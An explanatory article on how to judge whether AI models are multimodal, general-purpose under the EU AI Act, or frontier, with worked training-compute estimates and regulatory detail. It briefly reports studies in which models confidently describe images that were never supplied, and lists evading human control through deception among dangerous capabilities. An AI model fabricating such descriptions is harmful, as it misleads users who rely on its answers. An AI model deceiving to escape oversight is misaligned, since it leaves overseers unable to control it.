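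A model that receives audio may still base its answer mainly on the words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) describes a way to check this. The researchers use recordings in which the emotion in the words either matches or conflicts with the tone of voice. They ask the model to identify the speaker's emotion from the text alone, the audio alone, and both together.

### What the documentation lists

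The simplest check is to read the developer's list of the model's inputs and outputs. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' pages, includes the two models from Anthropic and Google below. The Llama entry follows Meta's documentation.

| Model | Documented inputs | Documented outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Text and images | Text |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Text, images, audio, video and PDFs | Text, but not images or audio |
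| Llama 3.1 405B | Text | Text, including code |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can use an image of a slide as a guide and make new slides with matching colours and text sizes, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). It therefore accepts images as well as text. Google's Gemini Decision 1 accepts text, images, audio, video and PDFs, but Newsroom America describes it as scoring yes/no, multiple-choice and similar questions. Like CLIP, it is multimodal but not designed to write or draw.

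A product's list of supported inputs and outputs may not show whether its main model is multimodal. A product that accepts PDFs might extract the words and discard the pictures. A language model can write code that another program turns into a drawing, but the model's own output is still text. If a chatbot sends requests for pictures to a separate image generator, the system produces images but its main model may not. A buyer or regulator should therefore ask which inputs reach the main model without first being converted to text, and which model produces each output.

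### Removing the image or the sound

A model may receive an image and still make little use of it. Researchers test this by asking the same questions with and without the image. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on six common benchmarks, three general and three medical, with questions about pictures or videos. The researchers removed the pictures and videos but left the prompts unchanged, so the models weren't told that anything was missing. The models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% depending on the benchmark.

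These percentages include lucky guesses, so they make the models look less dependent on images than they are. MMMU-Pro is a set of 1,730 university-level questions, which the researchers used with four options each. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them (48%) correctly without images and 76% with images, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 25%, so GPT-5.1 was 23 points above chance without images and 51 points above chance with them. It therefore kept only about 45% of its advantage over chance.

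The correction also affects one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the improvement from adding them. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 48 points without images and gained 28 with them. Subtracting chance reduces the first figure to 23, so the images contributed more. The problem is worse for yes/no questions, where random guessing scores 50% on average. One of the three medical benchmarks consisted entirely of such questions.

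Two things could explain the remaining 23 points. Some questions can be answered from their text alone, and others may have appeared in the training data. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On separate test questions, it outperformed the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on a visual benchmark therefore does not prove that a model is multimodal.

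The researchers also asked 200 questions about pictures they had not supplied. On average, the models they tested gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and said the plate was from Texas. If an upload failed in a hospital, a similar error could lead to an invented diagnosis. Buyers can test for this by leaving out the attachment and checking whether the product asks for it.

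Other studies found much larger drops in accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image but only 5–9% without it. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes/no questions fell from 94% with the image to 50% without it. Without the image, it answered "no" to every question, which was correct half the time.

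A large drop in a model's score when the images are removed is good evidence that it uses them, but a small drop is harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports drops of up to 60 percentage points on some tasks and almost none on others. In one of the tasks without a drop, all three models scored 0% even with the images, so the task was too hard for them. In another, a multiple-choice test with a fixed layout, one model scored 100% without images.

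The same method works for sound. *Don't CLAP* (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, to choose the caption that matched a piece of music. The model was right 64.4% of the time from the captions alone and 68.1% with the recording. For questions about timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note, adding the recording reduced accuracy from 68.2% to 63.9%. Documentation that lists audio as an input would be accurate, but readers would learn little from it about how well the model uses audio.

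Anyone running this test should write new questions, since models may have trained on public ones, and subtract the score expected from guessing. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) recommends leaving out the audio entirely rather than replacing it with silence, because a silent recording is itself an input that could affect the answer. Swapping a picture for a different one is also a useful check, provided the correct answer changes with it.

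Some researchers discard every question that at least one model answers correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues used three models and removed about 75% of MMMU-Pro, but three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58% (1 − 0.75³). *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found a similar problem with five models. Discarding questions this way removed 61% of the multiple-choice questions in its benchmark, while guessing would have removed about 70%.

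### Modalities and the frontier

Accepting more kinds of input does not make a model one of the most capable. All the Gemini 4 models accept the same inputs, according to TecAdmin, but Google presents Carbon as its most capable reasoning model and Hydrogen as a fast one for everyday use. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts fewer kinds of input than Carbon, but Mynavi News reports that Fable scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability and Carbon scored 60.

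Modalities can affect a model's legal status in the EU. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, and point (d) includes the model's input and output modalities, such as text to text, text to image and multimodality. Point (d) also covers the state of the art for each modality and specific types of data such as biological sequences.

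Annex XIII sets no minimum number of modalities, and a text-only model can also qualify. According to recital 111, the Commission decides through an overall assessment that also considers factors such as the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy. The annex applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that only captions photographs would not come under it merely because it handles both images and text.

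### Verdicts for the six examples

The table applies each definition to the product's main model. The entries for speech and image systems cover the simplest version of each, which takes one kind of input.

| System | More than one kind of data? | Several kinds of input? | Joint representation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | No |
| Text-to-speech system | Yes | No, unless it accepts a voice sample | Depends on the design |
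| Speech transcriber | Yes | No, unless it accepts a text prompt | Arguable |
| Image generator | Yes | No, unless it accepts pictures | Arguable |
| Chatbot on Llama 3.1 405B | No | No | No |
| Chatbot on a leading model of late 2026 | Yes, for the models named above | Yes | Yes, if it processes image and text tokens together |

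## How to tell whether a model is general-purpose

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently. The AI Act's definition contains no numbers, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or make images or video from text. Some models that pass this test are too narrow to qualify, and others may qualify without passing it.

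### The definition in Article 3(63)

*General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, breaks down the Act's definition. The most important part is breadth, which means the model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Developers must also be able to integrate it into a variety of other products.

The Act mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, a method in which the text itself supplies the right answers. This is only a typical case, so a model trained another way can also qualify. The classification is the same whether the developer offers the model as a download or as an online service. Models used only for research, development or prototyping are exempt until they reach the market.

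The Act does not specify how many tasks make "a wide range", or how different they must be to count as distinct. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, can transcribe many languages, translate speech into English and identify the language someone is speaking. Those are arguably three tasks, but it is hard to call that significant generality, because all of them concern what a speaker said in a recording, and Whisper cannot summarise a meeting or answer a question about it.

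### Foundation models and general-purpose models

The definition resembles the one that Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford gave for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Many writers treat "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" as synonyms. For example, the Reuters report *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025), which covers the EU rules, refers to "general-purpose AI (GPAI) or foundation models" as a single group.

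Stanford's definition requires broad training data, which the AI Act's definition treats only as typical. Stanford's definition also depends on what people can adapt the model to do, while the Act's depends on what the model can do competently.

The second difference matters for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Bommasani and colleagues list it as a foundation model, and developers have used it in image search, photo classification and image generators. But on its own, CLIP only measures how well a picture fits a piece of text, so it probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act. GPT-3, which they also list, meets both definitions because it can translate, summarise and answer questions without further training.

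### Why the Act needed a class for broad models

Most of the AI Act's categories depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applicants' CVs and scoring borrowers' credit among the high-risk uses. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises, a system belongs to this high-risk group only if its intended purpose matches a use on the Act's list.

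Classifying AI systems by purpose works badly for a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which can sort CVs, plan menus and write code, and which Meta did not build for any one of these tasks. A company that turns the model into a CV sorter has to meet the high-risk rules, but only Meta knows in detail how it trained and tested the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are part of a set of rules that addresses this problem by giving the model's developer its own duties. Companies that build on a model need information about its abilities and limits to integrate it into their products and to comply with the law themselves.

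Whether a finished system is high-risk is a separate question from whether its model is general-purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending those uses, according to a legal update by Mayer Brown (2026). A chatbot advertised for any office task could therefore be a high-risk system even if no customer ever used it to sort CVs.

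### The Commission's test

Generality is difficult to measure directly. The European Commission concludes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it cannot list precisely the tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose. It had also considered benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), but an earlier draft called them "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The Commission may still use them in future.

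It settled on two conditions that developers can check more easily:

- The model's training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

Training compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, so a single compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for size and data.

To arrive at 10^23 FLOP, the Commission started from recital 98 of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general. It then estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and 10^23 is near the lower end.

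Parameter count and training compute can lead to different classifications of the same model. The model trained with the least compute had 3.8 billion parameters, so it meets the recital's size requirement but falls below the Commission's compute threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and says it may change its approach.

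### Why the threshold rose tenfold

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. This looked reasonable because several of the draft's reference models had used less than 10^23. The Commission later decided that these models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. It removed them from the comparison and raised the threshold.

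Fewer models now meet the test than developers had expected, as the law firm Freshfields points out, but the class is still large. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be.

### Why language counts as a sign of generality

The European Commission argues that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives them such a wide range of abilities. A model that writes text can draft a contract, explain a medical term or fix a program without any change to its design. The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses, but it still counts them as general-purpose because users can request almost any picture or scene in a written prompt.

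This argument is persuasive for models that compose their own sentences but much weaker for text-to-speech and transcription models, where the words come from the user or the speaker. Those models still literally generate language, so they can pass the test, and the Commission has to exclude them separately.

### Exceptions in both directions

The test is only indicative. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality or can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives several example models, most of them trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

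| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Passes the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model with narrow abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Text-to-speech model | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Model that sharpens images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music generator that sings lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
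| Chess or video-game model | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No | No |

Text-to-speech therefore has its own example, so its exclusion does not depend on an analogy with transcription. The exclusion applies only to a model that can do little besides read text aloud. A model that can also hold a conversation, as GPT-4o can, would not be excluded.

The image-sharpening example is odd because such a model starts from a picture and may take no text, so it does not obviously generate images from text. The Commission treats it as passing the test anyway, then excludes it for being too narrow. A developer reading the two conditions literally might have excluded it before considering how narrow it is, with the same result.

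The opposite exception covers models that fail the test but are general enough to qualify. The Commission gives no example, but a plausible one is the language model with 3.8 billion parameters on its list of eight models, which falls 25% short of the threshold. If that model can translate, summarise and write code competently, it is a general-purpose model, and its developer has the same basic duties as the developer of a model just above the threshold.

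A model could also fail because of its outputs. Google's Gemini Decision 1, the model described earlier that scores yes/no, multiple-choice and similar questions, may be an example. If it does not generate language, it fails the second condition however much compute Google used. But such questions can cover medicine, law or engineering, so there is a reasonable argument that it performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not settle such a case.

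### When someone modifies a model

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. The Commission treats a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

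Meta reports about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so a third is roughly 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose a retailer trains the model further on its customer-service records, using 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.03% of the original compute. Meta remains the provider of the model, and the retailer is responsible only for the chatbot it builds.

The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute with a larger model. If the retailer used the same records to fine-tune a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it would need only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One model of that size on the Commission's list took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the retailer would again use less than 0.03% of that amount. A fixed limit would have discouraged companies from modifying large models much more than from modifying small ones.

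Some developers do not publish their training compute. If the company modifying a model cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- For most general-purpose models, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23.
- For models with systemic risk, it is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 at which the law presumes that a model belongs to that class.

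The substitute limit is usually stricter than the limit that applies when the real figure is available. For a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute would be about a quarter as high.

The rule applies only to companies that modify a model developed by another company. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B further itself, the European Commission would regard the result as the same model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, but expects the rule to matter more as companies spend more on fine-tuning.

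### The status of the guidelines

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. On 24 August its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have already checked their models against the criteria.

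The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. Formal adoption had to wait until they were translated into all the EU's languages and followed in November, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Mayer Brown dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, which is probably an error for 2025 rather than the date of a revised version. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines published as late as 20 July 2026, but its only entry for general-purpose models is the 2025 text.

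### Verdicts for the six examples

The verdicts apply to the main model in each product, since a narrow product can contain a broad model. A spam filter that uses a chatbot's underlying model to label emails contains a general-purpose model, even though the filter does only one job. The verdict in the table is for a spam filter with its own small model.

The image generator is the least certain case. The only image model on the Commission's list has a billion parameters and took about 10^23 FLOP to train, almost exactly the threshold. Larger generators more clearly qualify as general-purpose, provided they can make many kinds of picture.

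| System | Is its main model general-purpose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | It only sorts email |
| Text-to-speech system | No | It only reads text aloud, whatever its training compute |
| Speech transcriber | No | It only turns speech into text |
| Image generator | Usually, if training took more than 10^23 FLOP | It can make a wide range of pictures from text |
| Chatbot on Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | It writes text on many subjects, and training took about 380 times the threshold |
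| Chatbot on a leading model of late 2026 | Yes | It does a wide range of tasks, even if the developer keeps its compute secret |

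## How to estimate a model's training compute

The EU's thresholds for training compute are 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. Developers can't measure training compute from a finished model, so they have to calculate it, either from the model's design and training data or from the chips that trained it. The European Commission describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines. Developers may use any other method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%.

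### Counting from the architecture

For a standard language model, the training compute C is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated text each time it is used. One model on the Commission's list was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations each parameter requires for each token. Two of them occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, as the small spam filter does when it scores an email.

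The other four belong to the backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations for each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the correction can continue to the previous layer. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Changing the parameters afterwards adds little, because developers usually do it only once for each large batch of examples.

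Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the other tokens in the text, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, ignores this work when the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so the missing work would add about 4% to its estimate with texts of 8,192 tokens and about two thirds with texts of 131,072 tokens.

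The Commission's version of this condition compares a twelfth of the text length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width, which looks like a mistake. Any model with billions of parameters would meet the condition, even if it trained on texts long enough to make the formula badly wrong.

The formula leaves out the work that depends on text length. Smaller models are usually narrower, so this omission can matter at shorter text lengths. For Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives about 9.5 × 10^23, which is 31% higher, probably because its figure includes that work.

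### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses some experts for every token and selects the others token by token.

P should include only the active parameters, those the model uses for each token, because an expert that does not process a token performs no operations on it. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B, for example, has 300 billion parameters in total and 47 billion active, as its name indicates. Training a model of this size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

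The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, developers use a more general rule and multiply the number of passes by the number of operations in each pass. For a mixture of experts, this means counting only the active parameters.

### Counting from the hardware

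A developer can also start from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, utilisation is typically 30–50% in large training runs.

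The Commission applies this method to a language model with a billion parameters, which it calls Model H. Training took 370,000 chip-hours, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. The chips were Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

1. 370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.33 × 10^9 seconds of chip time.
2. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.33 × 10^9 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP.
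3. The Commission's estimate is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the implied utilisation is 6.5 × 10^23 / 1.32 × 10^24 ≈ 49%.

The annex says only that utilisation is the same as in an earlier example, where it is 50%. Exactly 50% would give 6.6 × 10^23, so the difference is probably due to rounding. At 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range, the result would be 4.0 × 10^23.

Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the number format it trained with. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

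The architecture formula implies that Model H, which has a billion parameters, would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That number is strangely high, at three times what the Commission's list gives for any other language model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which is the same size, took 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 9 trillion tokens.

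The Commission does not name its models, but if Model H is Llama-3.2-1B, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 12 and fall on opposite sides of the 10^23 threshold. The training that the formula counts would have used only about 4% of the chips' capacity. Some of the chip time may have gone into other work, such as running larger models whose outputs the small one learned from.

Epoch AI prefers the architecture method when it has enough information, because outsiders usually have to guess hardware utilisation. In Epoch AI's analysis of what drives growth in training compute, only 22 models had a utilisation estimate.

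### What counts as training

For the European Commission's 10^23 threshold, developers count only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative training compute, which in principle includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Part of cumulative training compute? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
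| Reinforcement learning | Yes, although the guidelines do not name it |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of models whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
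| Training separate models that score the main model's answers | No |

Synthetic data is material that an AI model has generated. Developers can leave out the computation used to generate it if the data is publicly accessible, because they may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. If the data is private, they must count the computation for every sample, including those they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

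Generating samples that are later discarded can take up most of the total training compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, and its developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on the 100 billion selected tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 100 billion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generation therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the computation.

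Reinforcement learning is similar. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts towards the 10^25 threshold because it updates parameters. The compute used to generate the attempts should count as well, since they are private data that the model generated for its own training.

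In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the parent. How much of the parent's computation to include makes a big difference. *Scaling with Collapse* gives three figures for Google's Gemma-3-12B:

- 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training the model itself
- 2.5 × 10^24 after adding the cost of running the parent to produce its outputs
- 5.8 × 10^24 after also adding the cost of training the parent

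The Commission's rules exclude the compute used to train the parent, so the highest figure is too high. The rules do not specifically mention the compute used to run the parent, but its outputs contribute to the smaller model's abilities, so 2.5 × 10^24 is probably the right figure for the cumulative count.

### Estimating before training starts

The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins. This is realistic because they have to reserve chips and choose the model's size and training data in advance. If the estimate reaches the systemic-risk threshold, the developer has to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the model's compute, including after release.

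For example, training a dense model with 250 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens would take 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning later added 1.2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

The 30% margin applies to the reported estimate, so a developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines base notification on the estimate, not the top of the range. A developer whose true compute is above the threshold therefore doesn't have to notify if its best estimate was below it, but it must document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

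### How outsiders estimate closed models

Companies with closed models often don't publish parameter counts or training data, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from whatever evidence is available, including reports about chips, executives' remarks about costs, and benchmark scores.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Training hardware and duration | Low-precision |
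| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores, and a remark that training cost "a few $10M's" | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk | High-precision |

A hardware calculation suggests that the Grok 3 figure is plausible. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips would perform that many operations in about 135 days. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

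Estimates for closed models can look more exact than they are. Epoch AI's documentation gives 90% confidence ranges of a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. It uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the details of its chips and training time came from secondhand reports. Taken literally, a factor of 31 puts GPT-4's training compute between about 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another Epoch AI page describes the same estimate as "low-precision", which is the label used in the table.

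Researchers can estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and read off the compute that matches the closed model's score. They then take the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known figures for several models and estimating them from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the 10^25 threshold.

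Estimating compute from benchmark scores also becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. A newer model can get the same score with less training compute, so a curve based on older models will overestimate how much it used. Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores for OpenAI's o1 and similar "reasoning" models, which do much of their computing when they answer. These problems affect most of the leading models of 2026.

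As of mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and mentioned 22 others that were probably below the threshold but might not be. Informal guesses for the largest closed models of 2026 are around 10^27 FLOP, but they rest on assumptions that the developers have not confirmed. Epoch AI also extrapolates that there will be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but this forecast gives no figure for any particular model.

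*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of parameters in closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7, from how many facts they store. Even an accurate parameter count would not be enough to calculate training compute, because the formula also requires the number of training tokens and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters.

The training compute of the last of the six examples, the chatbot model from late 2026, is therefore uncertain. It is very probably above 10^25 FLOP, since GPT-4 had probably passed that level by 2023, but an outsider could not justify an estimate to two significant digits.

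### When the margin decides the result

Training Model B, the borderline image generator on the European Commission's list, took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's older A100, for which the Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.16 × 10^23 FLOP. The actual total depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieved.

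| Assumed utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5 × 10^22 | No |
| 40% | 8.6 × 10^22 | No |
| 50% | 1.08 × 10^23 | Yes |

The Commission assumes 50% and rounds the answer to 10^23. Since the test requires more than 10^23, the model meets it before rounding but not after. A 30% margin around the unrounded figure runs from 7.6 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23, so an estimate on either side of the threshold could satisfy the accuracy rule.

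The model would reach the threshold at a utilisation of about 46%, which is well within the usual range, so an outsider who knows only the chip hours could not tell whether it passes. Its developer should use the utilisation it measured during training and keep the records in case the Commission asks how it reached its figure.

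## How to tell whether a model is frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most laws instead define it by a fixed amount of training compute. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The EU's threshold is 10^25, but a model above it is only presumed to qualify, and the developer can contest that. These laws can therefore leave out one of the world's best models and still cover one that better models replaced long ago.

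Definitions of frontier models use four kinds of criteria: how a model compares with its rivals, what harm it could cause, how much computation went into training it, and how big its developer is.

### Comparison with the best models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. That November, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models".

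The Forum's definition requires a model to "exceed" the most advanced existing models, while the Bletchley Declaration's requires it to "match or exceed" them. Suppose the best available model scores 65 on a general index of ability. A new model that scores 66 fits both definitions, and one that scores 65 fits only the Declaration's. One that scores 60 fits neither, although many people in the industry would still call it a frontier model. Read strictly, the Forum's definition also stops applying to a model on the day it comes out, because it is then one of the existing models it would have to exceed.

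The word "today's" is ambiguous too. If it refers to November 2023, every model as capable as GPT-4 is permanently a frontier model, including much smaller and cheaper ones. If it refers to the present, GPT-4 stopped being a frontier model long ago. Most policy writers use "frontier" in this second sense.

The Bletchley Declaration also covers narrow AI systems that could cause harm, provided that they match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Most other definitions leave such systems out.

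In May 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The list has one model per company, so it looks more like a survey of leading developers than a ranking of models. By December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models, so at least three entries were out of date within seven months.

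A comparative definition never needs updating, which makes it useful in conversation. But it sets no limit on how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as frontier. A developer also cannot know during training what its competitors will release before training ends.

### Dangerous capabilities

Some definitions depend on the harm a model could do. Anderljung and colleagues, whose definition covers models that could severely threaten public safety, give four examples of the capabilities they have in mind:

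- allowing a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, with little instruction from the user
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- evading human control through deception

The word "could" lets this definition include the next generation of models. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that no model in use yet had capabilities this dangerous. They wanted to include future models because many of their proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They suggested that regulators could begin by looking at models trained with a very large amount of compute.

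President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, contained a definition closer to the model's actual performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces it. The order's term was "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision.
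- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can use it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of dangerous tasks were similar to those of Anderljung and colleagues but did not include disinformation. Safeguards did not affect a model's status. For example, a model that could answer questions about nerve agents well would qualify even if the chatbot built on it refused them all.

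A definition based on danger is closest to what worries lawmakers, but it is hard to apply. Someone has to decide how much help with a weapon counts as "substantially lowering the barrier" for a non-expert, and then test for it. The developer can't run those tests until the model is at least partly trained. The parameter requirement also excluded a model with 8 billion parameters, however dangerous it was.

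### Training compute

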